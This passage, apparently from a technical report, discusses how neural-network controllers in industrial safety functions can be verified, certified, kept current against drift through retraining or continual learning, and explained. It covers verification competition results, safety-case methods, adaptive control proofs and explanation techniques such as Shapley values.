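With α = 0, the right-hand side can reach 1. With α = 1, it is 0.5 for every x, and the proof is complete. Modern tools search for good values of α automatically. In a larger network, a line that fits well in one part of the input range may fit badly in another. The tools therefore also use a method called branch and bound, in which they split the problem, calculate new bounds for each part and split again where the bounds are still too loose.

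### Why verification can be slow

Each unit that can be on or off may double the number of cases to check. Good tools skip most of these cases, but no known method skips enough to be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete.

A problem belongs to the class NP if a suitable hint lets someone quickly check a correct "yes" answer. Here the question is whether any input makes the network break its rule. The hint is an input that does, and anyone can check it by running it through the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because every other problem in the class can be converted into them.

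The conversion can start from a famous problem called 3-SAT, where the task is to make every statement in a list true. Each statement looks like "a or not b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this statement is false only if a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, so the unit relu(b − a − c) gives 1 then and 0 otherwise. If the network subtracts the outputs of all such units from 1, its result is 1 exactly when every statement is true.

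A verifier might set a variable to one half instead of 0 or 1. To prevent this, a second output adds up relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) for all the variables. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A tool that could always decide whether some input makes the first output 1 and the second 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of 0s and 1s.

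A verification contest includes 100 networks of this kind. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that half of the underlying lists have a solution and half do not, so the organisers know the right answers and can catch faulty tools. But NP-completeness describes the worst case. In a network that controls a machine, many units stay on or stay off throughout a small range of inputs, and a tool does not have to split those.

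### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual test of verification tools on standard problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool succeeds by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. By July 2026 the contest had grown to 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in all. The table shows the four highest-scoring tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one.

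| Tool | Problems solved | Properties proved | Violations found | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | None listed |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | None listed |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner solved 94% of the problems. SuperSimple, which calculates bounds but never splits a problem into cases, found most of the violations the winner found but proved only about a quarter as many properties, so case splitting probably accounts for much of the difference. Vibecheck came second, although its developers spent only two months on it, using Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code.

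The competing teams voted on which sets of problems to include in the main track, and some of the people who proposed problems had already removed the easy cases, so the 94% does not estimate how often a proof would succeed in a plant. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, but size is a poor guide to difficulty, since some of its problems change a single pixel and others change all 150,528 input values at once. Including such a network in the contest also does not mean that any tool proved much about it.

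ACAS Xu is closer to the reactor controller. It consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. When researchers first checked its properties, some proofs took days and others never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each proof. The reactor's network has eight inputs but only 4,801 parameters, so proofs about it should often be practical.

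A more accurate network can be harder to verify. In one set of tests, the verification tool α,β-CROWN checked whether image classifiers would still give the right answer if every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changed by up to 2. The first network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and the tool proved that 66.0% would still be classified correctly after any such change. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but the tool could prove this for only 60.3%. The share of images on which the tool ran out of time, after 1,000 seconds, rose from 6.6% to 14.3%.

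A tool can also be wrong, as the last column of the results shows. If an engineer relied on a false proof, the mistake would be a systematic fault in every copy of the network. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to write out its proof, so that separate software can check it. Rounding can also cause errors, because proofs often assume exact arithmetic and computers round their results. An engineer who needs an output below 0.6 can allow for this by proving a stricter limit, such as 0.59.

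### Proofs about controllers

Proofs can reveal differences that ordinary training results hide. Cheng and colleagues studied a network that suggests how a car should move on a motorway. Its training data contained no example of the car steering into an occupied lane. They trained several versions of different sizes on the same data and calculated the highest average sideways speed that each could suggest towards a lane with a car in it. Across five versions, this maximum ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres a second, so training without examples of this manoeuvre had not guaranteed safe behaviour.

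They could not find the maximum for the largest version before time ran out, but they proved in about three hours that it was no more than 3 metres a second. Engineers usually need only this weaker kind of result, because a safety requirement sets a limit.

Proving a property of the network alone is rarely enough to show that a controller in a feedback loop is safe. Even if the reactor's network always opens the valve to at least 80% above 120 °C, the reactor is safe only if 80% provides enough cooling. The proof therefore has to include a model of the plant. One set of VNN-COMP problems, cersyve, combines the controller, the system's equations and its safety limits into a single network for each of nine common control tasks. The verification tool must prove that the system meets its limits in every state inside a safe region and never leaves that region. These systems have two to six state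 variables, and a real reactor may have more.

Another set concerns the stability of a small flying drone. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that has to keep falling until the drone settles. The set's designers replaced the equations of flight with a second neural network that approximates them, to make the problem easier for the tools. Any proof therefore applies to the approximation, and somebody still has to show how far the approximation can differ from a real drone.

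None of the problems that Ladner and colleagues describe comes from a controller in a working factory or process plant. The closest may be a set about electricity grids, in which a network predicts generator settings and tools check how badly a prediction could violate limits on voltage, power flow or generator output when demand varies. The designers acknowledge that their variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws. Adding a process-plant controller to the contest would be an inexpensive way to test how well these tools serve the industry.

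### Properties that nobody can write down

A verifier needs a property in mathematical form. Some properties are easy to write this way, such as "when the temperature is above 120 °C, the valve is at least 80% open" and "a higher temperature never makes the valve close". Engineers would like any cooling controller to have the second property.

To verify the rule "if there is a person in the picture, report a person", the verifier needs a definition, in terms of pixel values, of every image that contains a person. If engineers could write that definition, they could program it directly and would not need a network.

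The usual substitute is robustness. A tool takes one photograph of a worker and proves that no small change to the pixels will make the network miss the worker. This is useful against sensor noise, but the proof does not cover the next worker, or the same worker after a step to the left, which changes many pixels by large amounts. One set of VNN-COMP problems uses camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm forwards or 0.00025 degrees to one side.

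A more ambitious substitute, used in another set, is a second network that generates a picture of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The tool then proves that the network being tested estimates the distance correctly from the picture, over a small range of those five inputs. This gives "a vehicle 20 metres away" a mathematical definition, but one limited to the pictures the generator produces, so the proof does not include a snow-covered vehicle if the generator never produces one.

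Proof works best when a network's inputs are measurements with physical meanings, but conventional equipment can often protect those systems already. Proof is therefore less useful for the functions where networks are most attractive.

### From hazard to evidence

A safety case has to connect its proofs and tests to the harm they should prevent. Suppose a camera monitors the floor around a robot and must stop the robot before anyone comes within its reach. If the camera takes half a second to respond and the robot takes another second to stop, a person walking at about 1.6 metres a second covers about 2.4 metres. The engineers might therefore require the camera to detect people at least 3 metres from the edge of the robot's reach.

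The requirement "detect a person" still has to be made specific enough to test. Burton discusses a similar requirement for pedestrians and asks what characteristics define a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect one, how much of the pedestrian can be hidden, and how many consecutive misses are tolerable.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, divides this kind of argument into six stages. The claims for the camera might be as follows.

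| Stage | What the engineers have to show |
|---|---|
| Scope | A missed person could lead to an injury, and the camera's job is to prevent it |
| Safety requirements | Detecting anyone at least half visible, 3 metres away and within half a second, is enough |
| Data | The images include the people, postures and lighting that the site will have |
| Training | The type of network and the training method suit the requirements |
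| Verification | The finished network meets the requirements on images that its developers did not use |
| Deployment | It still meets them on the real camera, at the real site |

A reviewer can challenge any row. For example, the third claim fails if the site has a wheelchair user and the data include none, however good the test results are.

Burton's causal model helps engineers find such gaps. "Causal" here refers to how failures arise, not to whether the network understands cause and effect. The cause might be a shortage of wheelchair users in the training data. The resulting insufficiency is that the network recognises seated people poorly. When a wheelchair user enters, the network makes an error by reporting an empty floor. If no later check corrects the error, the robot keeps moving, which is the failure.

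Each step suggests a different kind of evidence. Engineers can measure how often the whole system fails, or study a particular weakness by testing the system on seated people in different lighting. Better training data might prevent some errors at the design stage, and a second sensor might catch some during operation. Burton expects that no single kind of evidence will usually be convincing and that developers will have to repeat this cycle several times. Some may have to limit the system to a narrower use, such as a site where everyone wears a reflective jacket.

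Burton wants engineers to justify each safeguard separately for every type of error it should catch, because a high overall success rate can hide a failure on one type. For example, a radar that catches 90% of the camera's misses might catch none of the people standing behind a metal rack.

Burton writes the ideal claim as a contract in which every input that satisfies the stated assumptions produces an output that satisfies the stated guarantees. In practice, engineers cannot prove this for a complex system, so they infer it from many smaller results. The remaining "leap of faith" should be as small as possible, but nobody has settled how small that is. A well-structured argument could still rest on weak evidence because, in Burton's view, safety specialists had described the structure of these arguments without saying what evidence was good enough, and machine-learning researchers had improved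 individual measures without showing that this reduced unsafe failures.

### Certified products

At least one manufacturer has had a camera with a neural network certified for functional safety. According to Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), the Czech company's NeuraSafe sensor has a SIL 1 certificate under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. When the sensor detects a person in a danger zone, it can stop a machine or keep it from starting. Invanta calls it the world's first certified camera sensor of its kind. Brno Region, a regional website, describes it as a camera combined with a neural network and an electronic module that communicates with the machine.

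This is evidence that certification is possible at the lowest level. Invanta's announcement does not name the certifier or give a detection rate. A buyer would need both, and would also need to know which lighting, distances and clothing the certificate covers. Invanta says it is working towards higher levels.

TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. The certificate covers how the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng manages product development, so it is not evidence of how often any particular network fails.

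More products may be on the way. The Danish Technological Institute writes in *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* that it is one of the few organisations in Europe approved to examine such machines, and it gives a camera that detects people around robots as an example. NVIDIA reports that the robot maker Agility is building its people-detection system on NVIDIA's safety platform. A project on humanoid robots at the German university RPTU is still developing a certification procedure and the safety cases to go with it.

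Sensors with a simpler task have reached higher levels. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) rates an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair as suitable for SIL 2 and for performance level d, the second-highest of five grades for machinery. It detects people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size, which testers can check with objects of known dimensions, and it does not have to identify them. Invanta's sensor has to identify what it detects because, according to Brno Region, a production line can keep running while a forklift collects material but has to stop if the driver gets out.

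## The case for learning after installation, and the case for freezing

A test record or a proof applies to one version of a network and one state of the plant. Even if engineers freeze the network, the plant changes as pipes foul, valves wear, suppliers change a raw material and technicians replace sensors. A network that passed every test may therefore give worse answers a year later. Engineers can let the network keep learning from live data, or they can keep it frozen and occasionally replace it with a retrained version that has passed its own tests.

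### How much frozen models decay

Many things can change at once in a membrane plant. According to *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems*, the membranes age, the feedwater varies with the seasons, and operators change sensors, pretreatment and cleaning chemicals. *An online intelligent detection method for slurry density* reports both sudden and gradual drift in data from a working mineral-processing plant, where the ore varied and the equipment aged.

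Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the damage directly in injection moulding, in which a machine forces molten plastic into a mould. In *Dynamic Monitoring Method of Polymer Injection Molding Product Quality*, they trained a neural network on the first 100 parts of a production run to predict each part's weight. They compared a frozen copy with versions retrained after part 236 and again after part 364, each time with 20 newly weighed parts. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of the predictions.

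| Parts | Frozen model | Retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 to 236 | 0.036 | – | – |
| 237 to 364 | 0.065 | 0.038 | – |
| 365 to 400 | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.031 |

The frozen model's error more than doubled within 300 parts, and the first retrained model soon began to lose accuracy as well. Some of the improvement from retraining may come from having more training data, since each update added a fifth of the original amount. The run was also short, with only 36 parts in the last group. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) had already described such "aging" outside plastics, in models for healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather.

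Drift may harm a frozen controller less than a frozen predictor, because feedback corrects part of the error without any learning. In the simplified reactor used earlier, a heat disturbance of 8 left the temperature 4 degrees above target, with the coolant valve 2 points further open. If scale in the jacket halved the valve's effect, the temperature at the same valve opening would be 6 degrees above target. But the frozen controller would respond by opening the valve further, and the reactor would settle at 5.3 degrees above target.

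### Tested behaviour and changing behaviour

The main objection to learning in service, stated in the introduction to TR 5469, is that continuous improvement undermines verification and validation, because the behaviour "progressively moves away" from what engineers rigorously tested. If the reactor's network updated its weights every second, it would go through 86,400 versions on its first day, with one second of evidence for each.

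Supporters of online learning can reply that consecutive versions of a network are almost identical, so evidence about one is also evidence about the next. This is reasonable for a few updates, but thousands of small changes in the same direction add up to a large one. Engineers could limit how far each weight may move and try to prove a safety property for every network within those limits, so that the proof also covers the versions produced by learning. But wider limits make the calculated bounds looser, and limits narrow enough for a proof may leave the network too little room to adapt.

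### How learning from live data goes wrong

Suppose the reactor runs on one catalyst for a year and then on another for three months. During those three months, every training step adjusts the weights to reduce the current error, including weights that the network needs for the first catalyst. When the first catalyst returns, the network may control the reactor badly. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that mixing data from all the tasks during training avoids this, because the program can then adjust the weights for all of them together. But a live stream supplies data only from the current task.

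Continued learning can make a network less accurate in rare states even if the plant never changes. TR 5469 warns that continuous observation may lead a model to overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. If the reactor is dangerously hot for one minute a month, that minute supplies 60 of about 2.6 million readings. Suppose the network's error is initially the same in the hot minute as in routine operation. An update that cut the routine error by 1% would lower the average error even if it made the error in the hot minute 400 times as large.

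The network's actions also affect the data it learns from. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) note in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that this happens in reinforcement learning even when the environment stays the same. A good temperature controller produces a log with few high temperatures, so later training on that log includes little about how to handle them. The problem is worse for a network that shuts the feed early to prevent a runaway. If it succeeds, the log records a shutdown and no runaway, exactly as it would after a false alarm, and training on such outcomes would teach the network to wait longer.

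Learning by trial and error would supply more varied data, but someone has to decide which trials are safe. TR 5469 singles out the danger of a system that explores at random while controlling the parameters of a hazardous process.

### Loss of plasticity

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network can become worse at learning new ones, an effect known as loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues gave networks a long series of equally difficult tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

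Their other experiment is closer to industrial control. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with a standard reinforcement-learning method on a floor whose friction never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they rarely responded to any input.

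A plant that changed once a month would take 167 years to reach 2,000 changes. But the ant's collapse happened without any such change, and at one step a second, 3 million steps take only 35 days. A reactor controller would not necessarily follow the same timetable, but a successful week-long trial would be weak evidence of how it would perform in the second month.

Penalising large weights reduced the problem in many of the tests. Dohare and colleagues did better with continual backpropagation, which is ordinary training except that it also gives a tiny proportion of the less-used units new random weights at each step. This kept the networks able to learn, apparently indefinitely. In a safety function, though, a unit might be little used because it responds only to the start of a runaway. Resetting it could remove a response that the plant needs once in twenty years.

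### Replay and separate modules

The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes stored examples with the new ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the storage grows with the number of tasks, but this matters little for the reactor, whose eight measurements a second, at four bytes each, take up about a gigabyte a year. Engineers could keep all of it and give the few dangerous minutes extra weight in training.

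*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) reports that replay greatly reduced forgetting when the old and new data would otherwise pull the weights in different directions, but added little where drift was mild. Replay can also fail. In *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), networks learned the equations of motion of several mathematical systems in turn. The error on one of them, the Rössler system, rose from 2–4 to 5–15 even with frequent replay.

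Old records can become outdated. If scale has halved the cooling, replaying last year's data teaches the network that the jacket still cools as well as it did when clean. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes full-history retraining, which uses all the data, from sliding-window retraining, which discards the older samples. A sliding window would remove the outdated cooling data, but also the only recorded near-runaway. Engineers who had measured the new heat transfer could use it to recreate that event in a simulator.

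Another remedy is to add a separate module for each new condition. *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (2026) describes progressive neural networks, in which training preserves old skills by freezing the existing columns of units and adds a new column for new data. At the reactor, each catalyst could have its own module, which engineers test and freeze before use. The remaining risk is choosing the wrong module. Having an operator enter the catalyst's name can be more dependable than having a network infer it from temperatures, but a gradual change such as scaling has no obvious point at which to switch modules.

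### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation uses a single network and holds its important weights near their old values. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare it to attaching a spring to each weight. To learn a new task B after an old task A, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_B is the error on the new task, θ_i is a weight, and θ*_i is its value after the old task. F_i, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, measures how much the old task depends on that weight. Near the old optimum, F_i approximates how sharply the error on the old task curves upwards as the weight moves, so it acts as the stiffness of the spring. λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one.

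The effect appears with only two weights. After task A, both equal 1, with F₁ = 10 and F₂ = 0.1. Task B requires them to sum to 4, so L_B = (θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)². With λ = 1, different training methods give these results.

| Training on task B | θ₁ | θ₂ | Error on B | Estimated rise in error on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| No springs | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Equal springs, both with stiffness 10 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 2.04 | 0.41 |
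| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.02 | 2.89 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

With no penalty on changing the weights, training on task B moves both weights equally and ruins performance on task A. An equal penalty on both weights protects A but prevents the network from learning B. Elastic weight consolidation changes almost only the weight that A hardly needs.

The method worked in its original tests on handwritten digits and Atari games, but later results vary. *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* finds it ineffective for learning equations of motion. In *OD-ViTFScL*, Oshidele and Lin (2026) tested a variant of it on fault diagnosis in a simulated chemical plant. They report an average accuracy of 71.84% for their full system and 49.98% without the penalty.

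A safety engineer should also check which data produced the F values. Training programs usually average them over the old data, so a weight that matters only in one dangerous minute a month will have a low F and be held only weakly near its old value. Engineers could calculate F separately for the dangerous states and use the larger of the two values for each weight, but they would still need examples of those states.

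### Continual learning on industrial data

Some of the best evidence for these remedies comes from visual inspection. *InCLAD* (Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo, 2026) tested nine methods for finding defects as products were introduced one after another. It scored them by ROC-AUC, on which random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. For judging whole images, models simply updated on the latest product averaged 0.588, while versions with replay or other continual-learning methods averaged 0.737.

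On a longer series of 27 products and materials from five datasets, simple updating scored between 0.53 and 0.55, little better than guessing, while the three strongest continual-learning methods reached about 0.79. The improvement is large, but simple updating is a weak baseline, and a factory that had kept its old images could instead retrain on all of them. Marcjan and colleagues acknowledge that public datasets only partly reflect the variation in real production lines and omit problems such as changing inspection hardware.

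The gains are smaller in machine monitoring. In *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis*, Risca, Lourenço and Marreiros (2025) trained a system to recognise bearing faults under 18 operating conditions. It had a separate classifier for each condition and replayed 10% of the old data. The best version averaged 88.96% accuracy, compared with 86.35% for a standard continual-learning baseline, but accuracy in one condition stayed near 75%. They also found that existing bearing datasets lacked the variety, context and time stamps needed to validate continual learning properly, and called for field trials.

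Oshidele and Lin's chemical-plant test comes closest to the reactor. They used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation, and introduced nine faults in stages, with only a few examples of each new one. Their method averaged 71.84%, compared with 52.48% for the next-best methods. At one stage, three rival methods fell to between 13% and 20%.

The average hides the errors that would matter most to an operator. After the system had learned faults 6 and 7, it recognised only 272 samples of normal operation and mistook 333 others for fault 7. At the end, it recognised fault 9 in just 23 of 800 samples. A plant could not use such a system to trigger shutdowns. *ASBR-CL* notes more generally that a method with the best overall accuracy may still miss rare stages of deterioration.

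None of these systems moved a valve. Research on continual learning has concentrated on classifying data, usually images, and *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* calls work on predicting quantities still very limited. One example of such work is *Incremental Multi-Step Learning MLP Model for Online Soft Sensor Modeling*, which updates a neural soft sensor with new samples and includes a case study of a hydrogenation reactor. But an error in a soft sensor's estimate does not change the plant unless someone acts on it.

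The usual economic argument for continual learning is that retraining from scratch costs too much. *Methodological Advancements in Continual Learning and Industry 4.0 Applications* (Dalle Pezze, 2022) makes this case for manufacturing. The argument is persuasive for large image models that change often, but a computer could probably retrain the reactor's 4,801 weights in minutes. Most of the cost of updating a safety function lies in testing, which continual learning does not remove.

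### Detecting drift

However engineers update a model, they need to notice when it has become outdated. The direct method is to compare its recent errors with its earlier ones, which requires knowing the right answers. Engineers get the right answer after a minute if the network predicts the reactor's temperature a minute ahead, but they may never get it if the network predicts runaways.

Shen and colleagues detected drift without needing to know the correct output for each part. They trained a second network, called an autoencoder, to compress each part's sensor readings into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar readings more accurately than unfamiliar ones. A part counted as abnormal if its reconstruction error was more than six standard deviations above the training average. The system reported drift when over 60% of the latest 100 parts were abnormal.

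This design avoids alarms from a single odd part, but at least 61 abnormal parts must pass before it reacts. That delay may be acceptable for monitoring product weight, but not for a reactor that can overheat in minutes. The detector also monitors only the inputs, so it can miss concept drift, in which the correct response to the same inputs changes.

The detector also cannot tell a lasting change from a fault. Shen and colleagues describe a water leak at the mould's temperature controller that reduced the part weight from 12.6000 to 12.5882 grams. The weight recovered over about ten cycles after the repair. Retraining during the leak would have taught the network to treat a fault as normal operation. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems* similarly warns that online adaptation can carry errors from a faulty sensor into the model. A stuck thermometer would cause errors in a frozen network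 only until someone replaced the thermometer, but a network that had learned from its readings could stay wrong afterwards.

### Retraining offline with a way back

Controlled retraining puts people and tests between the new data and the running plant. At the reactor, engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Find out what changed, and repair the plant or the sensor if a fault is the cause.
2. Retrain a copy offline on checked data, including stored or simulated dangerous states.
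3. Repeat the full set of safety tests and proofs, as well as the tests of average accuracy.
4. Run the copy in parallel with the old version, recording its commands without sending them to the valve.
5. Let the copy control the plant for a trial period under a runtime supervisor, and keep the old version ready to return.

Running the new network in parallel is safe, but it tests the network only on temperatures that the old one produced. A simulation, and then the trial period, must show that the temperature stays steady when the new network's commands affect its own inputs. Phan and colleagues' retraining version of Simplex also corrects its network while another controller is in charge, but it returns control to the network automatically, without a new safety assessment.

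The system needs to be able to restore an earlier version because retraining can make a model worse. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) criticises research on drift for assuming that the response to drift is always an update. It proposes a system that retrains only if three conditions are met. If there are signs of drift but a condition fails, the system alerts people. If a new version does worse than its predecessor during its trial, the system restores the old one. This suits the reactor, except that after a change of catalyst the old network may be unsafe too, so the system should then switch to the fallback controller.

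This caution delays updates. *When to Retrain* (2026) points out that the outdated model stays in use while the new one trains. Shen and colleagues' old model likewise kept making predictions until its replacement was ready. For a safety function, the wait would include assessment and approval. TR 5469 adds the practical problems of knowing when it is safe to install an update and detecting that an update has failed.

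*When to Retrain* finds that companies commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because there is little evidence about when more sophisticated methods do better. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared monthly retraining with retraining after detected drift, for models that forecast how much processor and memory capacity computers would need. The drift-triggered models had lower errors on half of the time series, but the two approaches differed significantly on only one machine. The main benefit of waiting for drift was less frequent retraining. In a safety function, that would mean fewer versions to approve, but computer loads are a poor guide to how chemical plants drift.

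### Adaptive control and its proofs

Control engineers have long used controllers that adjust themselves, and for some of these they can prove stability. Let x be the reactor's temperature in degrees above target, and suppose that without extra cooling it grows at a rate a·x, where nobody knows a. The controller cools at a rate k·x, and the gain k rises whenever the temperature is off target:

dx/dt = a·x − k·x

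dk/dt = g·x²

Here g is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity that also appeared in the drone proofs:

E = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

Choose k* = a + c, where c is any positive number. The engineer does not need to know k*, because it appears only in the proof. Differentiating E and substituting the two equations gives

dE/dt = x²·(a − k) + (k − k*)·x² = −c·x²

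E therefore falls whenever the temperature is off target, so x and k stay within limits and x shrinks to zero, whatever the value of a. Tests on one frozen version cannot provide this kind of guarantee for a controller that learns while it runs.

The guarantee assumes that cooling acts at once and in the expected direction, that the valve never reaches its limit, and that the thermometer is exact. Suppose instead that cooling takes effect after 3 seconds, a is 0.1 per second, and the thermometer has random errors of about half a degree. The temperature then oscillates more and more widely if k exceeds about 0.46. Because k depends on the square of the measured deviation, it can only rise, even when the deviation is pure noise. With g at 0.001, noise alone would take k from 0.2 past 0.46 within about 17 minutes.

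Engineers can prevent this by stopping adaptation when the deviation is no larger than the noise, and by capping k. Both remedies are possible because engineers understand what the single adjustable number does. Similar proofs exist for some neural networks in which the learned weights only scale fixed functions. These proofs are much harder for a layered network like the reactor's, because changing a weight in one layer alters the effect of the weights in the next.

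### NASA's adaptive flight controllers

According to Ladkin, NASA flew an airliner with a neural network that engineers had trained beforehand and that continued to adapt in flight. The work followed a 1989 accident in which a DC-10 lost the use of its control surfaces and the crew had to steer with engine thrust alone. NASA modified an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, so that pilots could use their normal controls while the software translated their commands into different thrusts from the engines. The aircraft landed under this kind of control in August 1995.

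The better-documented example of learning is the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s. Ladkin reproduces the design of its controller, which combined an adaptive neural network with a conventional controller. The design was meant to let the pilot fly normally after damage to some control surfaces and to improve certain manoeuvres. When NASA simulated a jammed tail surface in flight, adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll as the pilot tried to correct it.

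Ladkin quotes NASA engineers as saying that they checked such controllers by Monte Carlo simulation over "an exhaustive state space". This means running a simulator many times under randomly chosen conditions, such as speed, altitude and damage. It covers far more combinations than test pilots can, but random samples cannot cover every possible state. A learning network's state also includes its current weights, so two aircraft at the same speed and height may respond differently because their networks learned from different events ten minutes earlier.

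The flights had protections that few plants could copy, with a pilot on board and a thinly populated part of the Mojave Desert below. The flights show that a network can adapt during real operation, but they do not establish a failure rate for a safety function with workers nearby.

### Evidence that could settle the choice

A useful trial would run four versions of the same controller on the same changing plant: one frozen, one retrained on a schedule, one retrained after detected drift, and one learning online. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Oshidele and Lin made this comparison. The trial would first need a realistic simulator, because it must include near-runaways and let the controllers' commands affect the data they receive.

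After every update, the testers should run each version on a fixed set of dangerous states that the version never trains on, and record its worst result as well as its average. They should also add faults that imitate drift, such as a stuck thermometer or a leak, and continue for months of simulated operation to expose any loss of plasticity. Online learning would have to produce fewer dangerous errors than scheduled retraining, even counting the time the retrained version spent waiting for approval. If it only reduced the average temperature error, that would support using it in production, behind a conventional trip.

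The choice between learning and freezing will probably depend on how fast the plant changes compared with how fast engineers can approve a new version. If scale reduces the reactor's heat transfer by 2% a month and the controller remains safe until the loss reaches 10%, engineers have five months to retrain it. They also know in advance when they will change the catalyst or replace a sensor. If the plant changes suddenly, it can switch to its fallback controller. The case for learning during operation is much stronger in a damaged aircraft, where the controller has only seconds to adapt and the aircraft cannot safely stop.

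## Do explanations of an opaque network make it safer?

Post-hoc explanation methods give a reason for a network's decision, such as shutting down a reactor or letting a machine start, without changing the network. Rudin objects that the reason must sometimes be wrong, but engineers use thermometers and tests that are sometimes wrong too. An explanation is evidence of safety if a faulty network would have produced a different one.

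Suppose one in five networks proposed for a job relies on something irrelevant, such as a lamp's reflection. A reviewer studies explanations of each network's decisions and approves 90% of the sound networks. The value of the review depends on how many of the faulty networks the reviewer also approves.

| Faulty networks that the reviewer approves | Share of approved networks that are faulty |
|---|---|
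| 20% | 5% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% |

In the last row, an approved network is as likely to be faulty as one that nobody reviewed, so the explanations have increased confidence but not safety. Even in the first row, the review does not show how often the approved networks fail.

### How the methods work

A saliency map shows how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is the change in output for a tiny change in each input. The corrected network from the verification example, y = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5), shows a weakness of this method. At x = 0.8 the output is 0.5, and a tiny change in x does not change it, so the gradient is zero even though x is the only input.

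Integrated gradients adds up the gradients between a baseline and the actual input. If a network's output equals x up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 after that, the gradient is 1 below 0.5 and 0 above it. For an input above 0.5, a baseline of 0 therefore gives x credit for the whole output of 0.5, while a baseline of 0.6 gives it none. An engineer who uses the result as evidence has to justify the baseline as well.

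Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for an output among the inputs. If a network estimates the risk of a runaway from the temperature and the state of the stirrer, Shapley values divide the credit for that estimate between the two.

| Temperature | Stirrer | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Running | 5% |
| High | Running | 20% |
| Normal | Stopped | 10% |
| High | Stopped | 65% |

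A high temperature adds 15 percentage points if the stirrer is running and 55 if it has stopped, so its Shapley value is the average, 35. The stirrer's is 25. The two values add up to the rise from 5% to 65%, but they don't show that 40 of those 60 points appear only when both faults occur. With the reactor's eight measurements, the calculation needs 256 combinations of normal and actual values. Some of these, such as a high temperature with a low coolant flow, may never have occurred in training, so the Shapley values depend partly on how the network responds to unfamiliar states.

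A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output, for example, "the feed would have stayed open at 117 °C". Anyone can check it by running the network on the changed input. However, the change may be physically impossible, or the search may have missed a smaller one. Formal verification can address the second problem with a robustness proof, which shows that no counterfactual exists within a stated distance of the original input.

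Concept-based methods test whether a network uses an idea that people recognise. To test for the concept of a wheelchair, for example, engineers collect pictures with and without one, find the pattern of internal activity that separates the two sets, and measure how strengthening that pattern changes the output. If every wheelchair picture comes from a hospital, the pattern may represent hospital corridors instead. The methods are also limited to concepts that engineers think to test.

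Analysis of internal features starts from the network instead. Researchers break a layer's activity into recurring patterns, work out what each pattern responds to, and switch patterns off to see whether the output changes. This could reveal a mechanism that nobody suspected. But the analysis would have to cover every route from input to output to count as safety evidence. Clause 9.6 of TR 5469 warns that understanding a network's middle layers is not enough, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate the explanation.

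### Maps that survive the loss of the network

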